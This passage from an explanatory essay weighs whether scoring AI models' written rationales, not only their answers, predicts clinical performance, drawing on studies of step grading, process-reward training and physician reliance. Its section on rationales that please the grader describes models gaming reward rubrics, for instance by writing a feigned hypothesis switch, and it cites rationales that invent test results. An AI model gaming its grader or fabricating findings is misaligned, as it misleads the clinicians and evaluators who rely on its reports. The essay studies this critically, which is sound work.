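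The hospital hopes that rationale scores will predict performance on new cases, as they did for the two models in the shortcut example. Those models had identical answer scores, but the one with fewer sound rationales did worse on patients whose records contained no cues. The hospital could have foreseen this from the original test only by looking at the rationale scores.

### Measuring what the rationale score adds

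To measure the incremental validity of a rationale score, an evaluator tests a set of models on old cases and on new or altered ones, and fits two regressions, which find the weights that give the best predictions:

new accuracy = *a* + *b* × old accuracy

new accuracy = *a* + *b* × old accuracy + *c* × rationale score

Each regression has an R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that it explains. The incremental validity is the second R² minus the first. It depends on three correlations: *p* between old and new accuracy, *q* between rationale score and new accuracy, and *s* between rationale score and old accuracy.

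gain in R² = (*q* − *ps*)² ÷ (1 − *s*²)

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.6. Old accuracy alone then explains 64% of the variation in new accuracy. If *s* is 0.75, the gain is zero, because 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.6. The rationale score then predicts new accuracy only because it rises and falls with old accuracy, which the evaluator already has. If *s* is 0.3, the gain is 0.14, and the two scores together explain 78%.

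A correlation between rationale scores and accuracy on the same cases therefore can't establish incremental validity. It gives only *s*, and a high *s* often means the rationale score is redundant. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to prompt wording, reports that right answers came with higher reasoning scores on every benchmark. This suggests the scores weren't pure noise, but a grader who recognised the right answers and marked them generously would produce the same pattern.

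The new cases also have to differ enough from the old ones that accuracy on the old cases doesn't fully predict accuracy on the new ones. In one condition of *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 94.0% of some very long logic problems but only 65.0% of equivalent versions. If every model dropped by the same 29 points, old accuracy would still predict new accuracy perfectly, so a rationale score could improve the prediction only if some models dropped more than others.

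In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded reasoning on four qualities. Three of them (internal consistency, logical flow and the usefulness of each step) correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, so grading all three gives little more information than grading one. The fourth, whether the reasoning kept to the facts of the problem, correlated with the others at only 0.35 to 0.61. An evaluator who can check only two of the four qualities should probably include this one.

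### Seventeen models that had to ask for test results

Most medical benchmarks give the model all the facts. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, required 32 models to request them. The 20 difficult cases, mostly blood cancers, each had three rounds. In each round, a model requested one piece of information at a time until it gave a diagnosis, a differential diagnosis and a treatment plan. Overall accuracy was the average of the scores for these three answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 68.1%.

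Seventeen of the models showed their full reasoning, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded on an adapted version of R-IDEA, the ten-point scale for documented clinical reasoning. The average was 8.22, and 91% of the scores were at or above 6, a proposed threshold for high-quality reasoning. Across the 17 models, the correlation between R-IDEA scores and overall accuracy was 0.56.

The study's abstract calls the reasoning scores decorrelated from accuracy, which is too strong for a correlation of 0.56. But with so few models the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.11 to 0.82. There were also large exceptions to the trend. GPT-OSS 120B scored 8.90 for its reasoning but only 56.4% for accuracy, while MiniMax M2.1 had the second-highest accuracy of all 32 models, at 66.3%, and a below-average reasoning score of 7.82.

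These results suggest that models with better-graded rationales tended to be more accurate on the same cases, but not reliably enough for either score to replace the other. They don't establish incremental validity, meaning that rationale scores improve predictions of performance beyond what outcome scores alone allow, because the models weren't tested on new cases.

The published scores allow a rough demonstration, using the treatment score as a stand-in for performance on new cases. R-IDEA has a correlation of 0.51 with the treatment score. Diagnostic accuracy alone explains about 54% of the variation in treatment scores, and adding R-IDEA raises this only to 55%. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a much larger gain, and the treatment scores come from the same patients as the other scores, so this illustrates the method more than it tests R-IDEA.

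R-IDEA agreed least with the accuracy score for the differential diagnosis (0.38), although four of its ten points are for listing and weighing the possible diagnoses. The accuracy score was based on comparing each model's list with an expert's, whereas the R-IDEA score depended on how broad and well ordered the list was, so a model could score well on R-IDEA by arguing well for the wrong list.

A much simpler measure, the share of the available information that a model requested, predicted accuracy better than R-IDEA did, with a correlation of 0.69 across all 32 models. In the final round, the models requested only about 26% of the available information. A model can request too little and still get a high reasoning score. With the hip patient, a model that never asked about the legs could write a well-organised case for pneumonia, and a grader who looked only at how it used the facts it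 had might find little to criticise.

One of the models under test also graded the reasoning. Claude models took three of the top four places, but two others came 11th and 14th, so there is no obvious favouritism. One of the researchers checked 50 of the 1,008 evaluations.

### Grading steps and grading whole answers

If rationale scores contain information that answers don't, checking the steps should reveal errors that checking the answer misses. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared the two methods on mathematics, science and coding problems, using reasoning models as graders without an answer key.

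The step graders were more cautious. When they accepted every step, the final answer was usually right, but they rejected more solutions that had reached the right answer. The researchers read 90 of these rejected solutions and found that in 40 of them (44.4%), the first step the grader had flagged contained a real error. One solution, to a problem about two circles that both pass through the origin, wrongly ruled out the origin as a point where they met but still reached the right answer.

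In eight of the 40 solutions, a later step corrected the error. The other 50 flags were false alarms. In these, the grader had objected to correct reasoning, to a plan or restatement of the problem, or to a fragment that made no sense because the software had split the solution in the wrong place.

Step grading can therefore detect errors that checking only the final answer would miss, but more than half of the grader's objections in this sample were mistaken. The grader was a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, and better ones may raise fewer false alarms. The 44.4% figure doesn't measure how often solutions with right answers contain bad steps, because the researchers read only solutions that the grader had flagged.

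Combining outcome scores and step scores worked better than using either alone to choose the best of several solutions. The best combination gave more weight to the outcome scores. The outcome grader often rated several solutions almost equally, and the step scores then helped to choose among them.

This resembles incremental validity because a second score improves a prediction, but the prediction is about the same solution. The outcome grader's score is also only an estimate of whether the answer is right. An evaluator with an answer key can check that without the step scores, but still has to test whether they predict performance on new problems.

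### Training on answers and training on steps

Developers can also use scores to train models. If rewarding good steps produces better answers to new questions than rewarding right answers alone, that is indirect evidence that step scores contain extra information. The early comparisons were in mathematics.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models at DeepMind on primary-school math problems. One version learned from solutions that reached the right answer, whatever their steps, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Each version's final answer was the most common one among 96 attempts.

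| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The figures in the second column are noisy because the people who marked the steps often disagreed. Still, the two versions are a real example of the kind of pair the hospital worries about, since they were about equally accurate but one gave flawed reasoning for its right answers far more often.

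Uesato and colleagues then tested their models on pre-algebra problems from a different dataset. All of them got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of training. This is close to a direct test of whether better reasoning scores predict better answers on new problems, and here they apparently did not. But the test is weak because the researchers compared only a few models, now very old, on problems that were too hard for all of them.

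Another of their experiments was more favourable to step training. Each model skipped the 30% of questions on which a separate grader rated its answers least reliable. The error rate on the remaining questions fell to about a fifth of its previous level for models that had learned from human-written solutions, but only to about a third for the version trained on right answers. The researchers suggest that sounder steps may have made it easier for the grader to recognise which answers to trust.

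Results from mathematics may also understate the difference between the two kinds of training. A wrong step seldom leads to the right number, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards good steps. The DeepMind team trained one grader only on whether final answers were right, yet its verdicts matched human labels for the steps (85%) more often than the labels it was trained on (77%). In medicine, a model that invents a blood test can easily still choose the right scan, so training on answers would be less likely to discourage the invention.

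*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and got a clearer result. The OpenAI team trained models to grade solutions and left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. For each of 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, each grader chose one of 100 solutions. The grader trained on step labels chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for a simple majority vote.

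Because the examinations were new, the advantage of training the grader on step labels evidently carried over to unfamiliar questions. The experiment shows that step labels help a grader recognise good solutions, but it does not show that a model whose steps score well on one examination will do well on the next.

*LeanPRM* (2026) replaced human step labels with labels from proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Medicine has no equivalent of Lean, so developers there have used published evidence instead.

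### Rewarding evidence in medical models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a grader called Med-TIV that searches medical abstracts and textbooks while it checks a rationale. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote up to 32 rationales for each question, and the final answer was the most common answer among the rationales that Med-TIV accepted.

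Grading rationales with Med-TIV raised accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, from 61.0% for a single attempt to 75.3%. A majority vote without the grader reached 66.4%, so the grader accounted for about nine of the fourteen points gained. When a larger model wrote the rationales, the grader added only 0.7 points to the majority vote. In a separate comparison, searching the literature contributed about one point, and training the grader contributed the rest of the benefit. The study measured the accuracy of answers and gave no separate score for the rationales, so we can't tell whether the ones Med-TIV accepted were any better as explanations.

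Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report both in *FaithMed*. They trained two small Qwen3 models that could search for evidence before answering. Their 15-criterion rubric covered how a model asks a clinical question, finds evidence, appraises it, applies it to the patient and reviews the decision. In one version of the training, another language model's rubric marks were combined into a single reward for the whole response. The full FaithMed method rewarded each step separately. Both versions also rewarded right answers.

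The table gives average rubric scores across the five areas and average accuracy across seven medical benchmarks, both out of 100:

| Training | Rationales, 1.7B model | Answers, 1.7B model | Rationales, 4B model | Answers, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 38.6 | 35.1 | 52.5 |
| Right answers only | not reported | 41.0 | not reported | 56.5 |
| Right answers and whole rationale | 40.0 | 41.5 | 42.2 | 56.8 |
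| Right answers and each step | 47.4 | 47.8 | 50.7 | 61.2 |

Rewarding each step improved answer scores more than rewarding right answers alone, by 6.8 points in the smaller model and 4.7 in the larger one. (The paper's introduction gives an average gain of 10.8, but the average from its tables is 5.8.) More than half of the larger model's gain came from one benchmark of medical calculations. The benefit extended to new questions: on the three benchmarks kept out of training, the average gain was 5.7 points in the smaller model and 3.1 in the larger one.

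Both kinds of reward raised the rationales' rubric scores substantially over those of the untrained models. Rubric scores are missing for training on right answers alone. This omission matters because that training might have improved the rationales too.

Rewarding each step probably worked better because, with a single reward for the whole response, a sensible first search could lose credit when the model later misread what it found. The improvement in answers is good evidence that step-by-step feedback is useful for training, but it doesn't show that a hospital could use the finished model's rubric score to predict its accuracy.

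### Rationales that please the grader

Rewarding the whole rationale raised rubric scores seven or eight points above those of the untrained models, but accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than with training on right answers alone. When the models had first learned from a stronger model's examples, adding this reward lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in the smaller model and 0.3 in the larger one.

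One possible explanation is that the models learned to write what the grader scored highly. Every grader makes mistakes, and training reinforces whatever gets a high mark, including unsound rationales marked highly in error. If a grader gives high marks to 2% of unsound rationales, a model that writes 8 of them for a question has a 15% chance of getting at least one high mark (1 − 0.98⁸). If it writes 64, the chance is 73%. Training involves far more attempts and makes the successful ones more common.

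Some of FaithMed's criteria would be easy to satisfy in this way. One requires the model to name a tempting first hypothesis, identify a clue against it and switch to a better one. A response about the hip patient that began "I first suspected pneumonia, but the swollen calf points to an embolism" would meet this criterion even if the model had never considered pneumonia, while a response that went directly to embolism for good reasons would not. When the evidence is weak, another criterion accepts a single explicit hedge as a sign of well-judged uncertainty.

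Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the FaithMed rubric without fully eliminating unsupported claims. Their results can't show how often this happened. The rationales may have become more careful while leading to the same answers, which would be an improvement for a doctor who reads them. The paper prints pairs of responses in which the trained model's response is plainly better, but the researchers picked good examples from the trained model and poor ones from the untrained model. In a fairer check, clinicians would score a random sample from each model, using criteria not used in training and without knowing which model wrote each response.

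There is firmer evidence that choosing the top-scored answer from many attempts can favor answers the grader wrongly rates highly. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, a small reasoning model's single most likely answer was right on 50.0% of the problems in one mathematics competition and 85.5% in another. When a step grader chose among 64 attempts, accuracy fell to 40.0% and 73.5%. The first drop was only three problems out of 30, and a larger step grader did not lower accuracy on either competition. An outcome grader also lowered accuracy on the second competition, so the problem isn't limited to step graders.

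*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step grader can always be gamed, and favors fixed checks that a program can run. It does not test this claim experimentally, and such checks have limited use in medicine. A program can check that the hip patient's Wells points add up to 6, but not whether a normal D-dimer could exclude an embolism.

A rubric score that predicts performance on new patients very well can lose its incremental validity once a developer starts training on the rubric, because training can raise the score without improving the model's reasoning. A hospital that relies on a published study of a rubric should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on that rubric or a similar one.

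### When experts dispute the reasons

None of these studies directly tests incremental validity for contested rationales, and no other study found so far does. The mathematical studies had little need to, because competent people rarely dispute whether a step in a school problem is correct. Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark a step as neutral if it was technically valid but misleading or a poor suggestion, but that label records one person's doubt rather than a disagreement between experts. The medical studies each scored rationales against a single rubric.

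A direct test would be difficult because two contested rationales for the same answer usually lead to different answers only in cases where experts dispute the answer too. For a patient with a high probability of embolism and a normal D-dimer, a model that actually follows the judgement rationale would order a scan, while one that relies on the blood test would not. Doctors who disagree about the rationales would also disagree about which model was right, so whichever side wrote the answer key would determine the result in advance.

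The evaluator would need outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the D-dimer, such as scan results from patients who were all scanned whatever the blood test showed. The evaluator could then score each rationale twice, once against a single expert's preferred route and once against the closest of several accepted routes, and compare how much each score adds to accuracy in the regression. If the stricter score predicted no better, there would be no predictive reason to penalise the other routes.

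Such a study would have to be much larger than the one by Braitsch and colleagues. If accuracy on old cases explains 64% of the variation in accuracy on new ones, and a rationale score explains another 5 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 55 models for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The number is probably higher if several models come from the same company, because they provide less information than independent models. It may be easier to study individual responses. The evaluator would use only cases that a model had answered correctly, so that all had the same answer score, and check whether the model was more likely to stay correct on altered versions of the cases where its rationale had been better.

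## Choosing a scoring rule for a given use

A hospital that has to choose a model this year can't wait for that study. Suppose it gives two models the same 100 cases. Doctors check the answers, then score the rationales for the correct ones in two ways. One method gives credit for any line of reasoning on the panel's list, and the other only for rationales that match a single reference.

| | Model A | Model B |
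|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 92 | 88 |
| Right answers with an accepted route | 70 | 82 |
| Right answers that match the single reference | 66 | 52 |

Model A leads by 4 when only answers are scored and by 14 when rationales must follow the single reference, but Model B leads by 12 when any accepted route counts. About 76% of A's right answers have acceptable rationales, compared with 93% of B's. But A's acceptable rationales nearly always follow the reference (66 of 70), while B takes a different route in 30 of its 82. The hospital could use this table to justify buying either model, so it first has to decide what it wants to measure.

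### Kane's chain from a response to a decision

Messick's five kinds of evidence don't tell an evaluator which to collect first. A later method by the measurement specialist Michael Kane helps with this. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing out every step from a test response to the conclusion someone wants to draw, with the assumptions behind each step, and then checking whether the assumptions are plausible. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe the four usual steps, which for the hospital would be:

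1. Scoring: the mark reflects the quality of the response.
2. Generalization: the total on these 100 cases is close to what the model would get on other cases like them.
3. Extrapolation: a model that does well on test cases also does well with real patients.
4. Decision: that performance is a good enough reason to buy the model, or to let it act.

Evaluators should start with the step they trust least. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's method to machine learning and repeats his comparison of the steps to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can make the crossing impossible however strong the others are. Cook and Hatala give a medical example in which the decision step fails, the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test is reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because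 it leads to unnecessary biopsies and often to treatment that doesn't help.

The four steps aren't required. In *The interpretation-use argument*, Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) point out that Kane offered them as examples. They also describe how language testers split the last step into making the decision and finding out whether it helped.

Developers of AI benchmarks often skip this work. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were a model's capabilities. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

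### Ranking models

A marking error that lowers every model's score by the same number of points leaves the models' order unchanged, so a ranking can still be reliable when the scores themselves are useless. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a case in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, using the original method. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept their order.

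Generalization matters most when ranking models by their answers, because the main danger is that the choice of cases favoured one model by chance. Model A's lead of 4 is weak evidence, even if A got right every case that B did and four more. When two equally good models differ on four cases, one of them wins all four one time in eight. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers of the rest had no easy way to spot leads this weak. Physicians also may not notice such small differences. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians rated case analyses by several models, and the capability they perceived rose with benchmark scores, but by smaller amounts at higher scores.

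When models are ranked by their rationales, the ranking depends most on the scoring rule. B leads by 12 points when any accepted route counts, with a standard error of about 6 points if the two models succeed independently of each other. Scoring against the single reference instead moves the gap by 26 points. Testing more cases would shrink the standard error, but B would still lose far more points than the other model for using accepted routes that differ from the reference.

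The hospital should therefore rank rationales by accepted routes, unless its panel has been far too lenient. Suppose that a share *f* of the accepted rationales that depart from the reference are errors. Model A then has 70 − 4*f* good rationales and B has 82 − 30*f*. These are equal when *f* is 0.46, so B stays ahead unless nearly half of the accepted alternative routes are bad.

### Letting a system act without review

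If the model orders scans by itself, nobody reads its reasons beforehand, so even an excellent rationale can't stop a mistake. This use depends most on extrapolation, and the evidence on extrapolation is discouraging.

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, matched licensing-exam questions from MedQA with notes from real patients whose care involved the same drug or diagnosis, using ten sets of notes per question. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the real cases. It got 29% of the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, so a correct exam answer barely predicted whether it would get the matching cases right.

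The models' ranking didn't hold either, as the rank correlation between exam scores and real-case scores was about zero across the seven models in the study. The stable rankings on photographs may therefore be an unusually favourable case. This evidence is limited, though, because the models are old, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and two patients who need the same drug may otherwise have little in common. Newer models would surely score higher, but researchers would still have to check whether their exam scores predict their real-case scores.

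*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) proposes grading medical benchmarks from 0 to 2 on their link to clinical performance. A small clinical validation or an analysis of how well models agree with experts is enough for a 2. That standard may be reasonable for a benchmark, but it is much too low for a system that will act alone.

The hospital can avoid most of the problem by running the model silently on its own patients and comparing its choices with what later tests showed. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls this "replacement" because the local study makes the benchmark unnecessary for that decision rather than confirming the benchmark's results.

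Mistakes differ in how much harm they do, so counting right answers is still not enough. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, ask whether a decision rule reflects the real harms and benefits, treats groups of people fairly and avoids bad side effects on the wider system. Suppose a missed embolism is as bad as 20 unnecessary scans. If A's 8 errors are 3 missed embolisms and 5 unnecessary scans, they do as much harm as 65 unnecessary scans. If B's 12 errors are 1 missed embolism and 11 unnecessary scans, they do as much harm as 31. B would then be safer to use without supervision, although it is wrong more often. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues for the same reason that no single accuracy threshold can establish validity for every use.

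B's better rationales aren't a good enough reason to choose it for this job, since nobody has shown that adding rationale scores to answer scores improves predictions of performance on new patients. The hospital can still use the rationale scores to pick cases to alter and run again. The obvious ones are the 22 that A answered correctly but with unacceptable reasons.

### Giving advice that a clinician will check

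When a doctor reads the model's advice before acting, the hospital cares about what the doctor finally does. This use depends most on the decision step, and neither the model's score nor the doctor's record without the model can show how well the doctor decides with the advice.

A model's accuracy and a reviewer's success rate can't simply be multiplied to estimate how reliable the reviewed work will be, as Reynolds shows with an invented legal example. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant material. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research tool. Both figures are sound, but neither study measured omissions. If the tool leaves out a controlling case in 20% of its drafts, and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the finished memos will be defective. Reynolds adds that a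 better model may make errors that are harder to catch, so a reviewer's average success rate may be too optimistic for the highest-ranked models.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,298 members of the British public. Three models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Many of the people using the models left important symptoms out of their first message. Doctors would give the models better information, and the models tested were GPT-4o and two others of its generation, but the gap is very large.

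For the two imaginary models, suppose that doctors reject a right answer with bad reasons a share *x* of the time, and correct a wrong answer a share *y* of the time. Suppose also that they always follow a right answer with acceptable reasons. The number of right final decisions is then:

- with model A: 92 − 22*x* + 8*y*
- with model B: 88 − 6*x* + 12*y*

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people successfully overrode wrong AI advice about 40% of the time. If *y* is 0.4, B gives better results whenever *x* is above 0.15. So a hospital whose doctors take reasons seriously should prefer B, even though A is right more often.

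It is less clear whether doctors take a model's reasons seriously. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists advice from GPT-4. The radiologists followed the diagnosis about as often when the explanation was wrong as when it was correct. If *x* is close to zero, A keeps a small lead in right decisions, but its false reasons go unnoticed. An invented D-dimer result could then end up in the patient's notes and mislead the next doctor.

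Explanations can also make checking worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but had no detectable effect on their ability to override wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians. Those who were initially wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. But those who were initially right resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The researchers sorted the advice by whether it had a citation, so other differences between the questions may account for some of these results.

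Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. The hospital therefore needs to test doctors and the model together, and to include cases where the model gives persuasive reasons for a wrong answer.

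### A rule for accepting rationales

The following rule tries to be strict about errors and tolerant of real disagreement:

1. Reject a rationale with a defect that no qualified side defends: a false fact, an invented finding, or reasons that don't support the answer.
2. Otherwise, accept it if it follows any of the accepted routes.
3. If experts dispute something in it, and the dispute would change a later decision, require the rationale to mention the dispute.
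4. Require faithfulness only if the use relies on it.

The first part is a pass-or-fail test because an average would let a well-written summary make up for an invented blood test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* also warns against averaging away a serious weakness. The hospital can reject rationales that fail this test without taking a side in any medical argument. A strict grader would also reject a rationale for saying that the hip operation was eight days ago instead of nine. The hospital could sensibly record such harmless slips separately, as long as it decides which slips are harmless before it sees the scores.

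The second part removes the route penalty. The calculation for model B suggests that a single reference would rank the models better than a panel would only if the panel were very lenient.

The third part is needed because experts who agree now may disagree later. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, the regulation paper proposes asking whether the same action is justified under each. Psychiatrists with different theories of lithium can give the same dose and order the same blood tests, so a rationale for prescribing it needn't mention the theories. But if the hip patient's scanner broke down and a junior doctor ordered a D-dimer test in the meantime, doctors would disagree about whether a normal result justified cancelling the scan. The judgement rationale should therefore say that some doctors would accept a normal result here. Listing every dispute in medicine would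 make the relevant ones hard to find, so the panel should decide in advance which later decisions to consider.

The fourth part saves a lot of work, because a doctor who checks an argument for one scan doesn't need the experiments that test faithfulness. A hospital that monitors how the model decides does need them, as does a lender legally required to give its real reasons.

Applied to the hip patient, the rule gives these results:

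| Rationale | Ranking by reasons | Advice a doctor will check | Monitoring how the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | Accept | Accept with a note on the choice of scale | Accept if tests support its faithfulness |
| Judgement | Accept | Accept with a note on the D-dimer | Accept if tests support its faithfulness |
| Invented test | Reject | Reject | Reject, but investigate |
| Hinted | Accept | Accept with a note on the choice of scale | Reject |

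The ranking column leaves out the notes because nobody treats patients based on a ranking exercise. If a hospital is ranking models to use as advisers, it should count the notes too.

### A minority view that later proves right

Under this rule, a rationale passes if a qualified expert is prepared to defend its reasoning, even if most experts reject it. Semmelweis's rationale for the chlorine wash would have passed in 1847 because he was prepared to defend it, though a panel of Viennese doctors would probably have voted it down. It would have carried a note that others disagreed, since the dispute affected whether staff should wash after examining the woman with cancer.

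The danger is that almost any bad idea has one qualified defender. The panel can reduce this risk by asking the defender to reread the rationale some weeks later, answer the objections and point to evidence that other people can check. Semmelweis could have pointed to death rates from two clinics. A defender with only a conviction would fail, but would occasionally turn out to be right. Even then, the panel would have graded reasonably in rejecting a view that lacked evidence, and marking the panel down afterwards would be outcome bias.

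Medical scores, like legal references, need a date. A grader in early 1847 could have accepted the claim that the danger came only from corpses, but a grader today should reject it as false. If the hospital keeps the responses, it can rescore them when the evidence changes.

The rule gives no credit for a correct idea that no expert holds yet, and a language model may well produce one. If graders find no error in a new argument, they should mark it as unresolved and send it to someone who can investigate, rather than reject it because it isn't on the list.

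### A panel from one school of thought

If every member of the panel trained in a department that always uses the Wells score, they will report no disputes and list only one route. The rule then becomes equivalent to the single-reference method, and model B's score could fall from 82 towards 52 without anyone noticing a problem.

Adding members from the same department won't help. Reynolds similarly argues that 20 outputs from one version of a model are not 20 separate systems.

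The organisers should instead look for known disputes first and recruit people from each side. For the hip patient, they would see from the American and European guidelines that their list lacks clinical judgement. The doctors who reread a sample of the rationales rejected despite a right answer should come from another hospital. If they defend many of these rationales, the list is too short. This check would catch the bias of a single department, but not a mistake the whole profession shares.

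### A right answer with no reasons

A model might reply only "CT pulmonary angiography", which is the right answer but includes no reasoning that could contain a false fact. If the hospital counted this as an acceptable rationale, a model could get a perfect rationale score by never giving reasons. A ranking by answers should give the reply full marks, while a ranking by rationales should count it as not accepted but report it separately from rationales with errors.

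For a system that acts alone, a bare answer can be adequate as long as the hospital has tested the system on its own patients. The missing reasons matter only if staff would have used them for monitoring.

When a doctor will check the advice, a bare answer fails the rule because it contains nothing to check, but the evidence that reasons help is mixed. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists diagnosed 7.2 percentage points more cases correctly with step-by-step reasons than with a diagnosis alone. However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases against 75%). When the researchers kept only the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step reasons. That comparison was smaller and left out the cases where good advice had the most room to help,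 so it doesn't prove that the reasons were useless.

When a model gives only an answer, the doctor at least knows that they have to work out the reasons themselves. A persuasive rationale for a wrong answer may discourage them from doing so, as the study of citations suggests. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's, and show the model's reasons only when the two diagnoses differ. It could then test whether this leads to better decisions than always showing the reasons.
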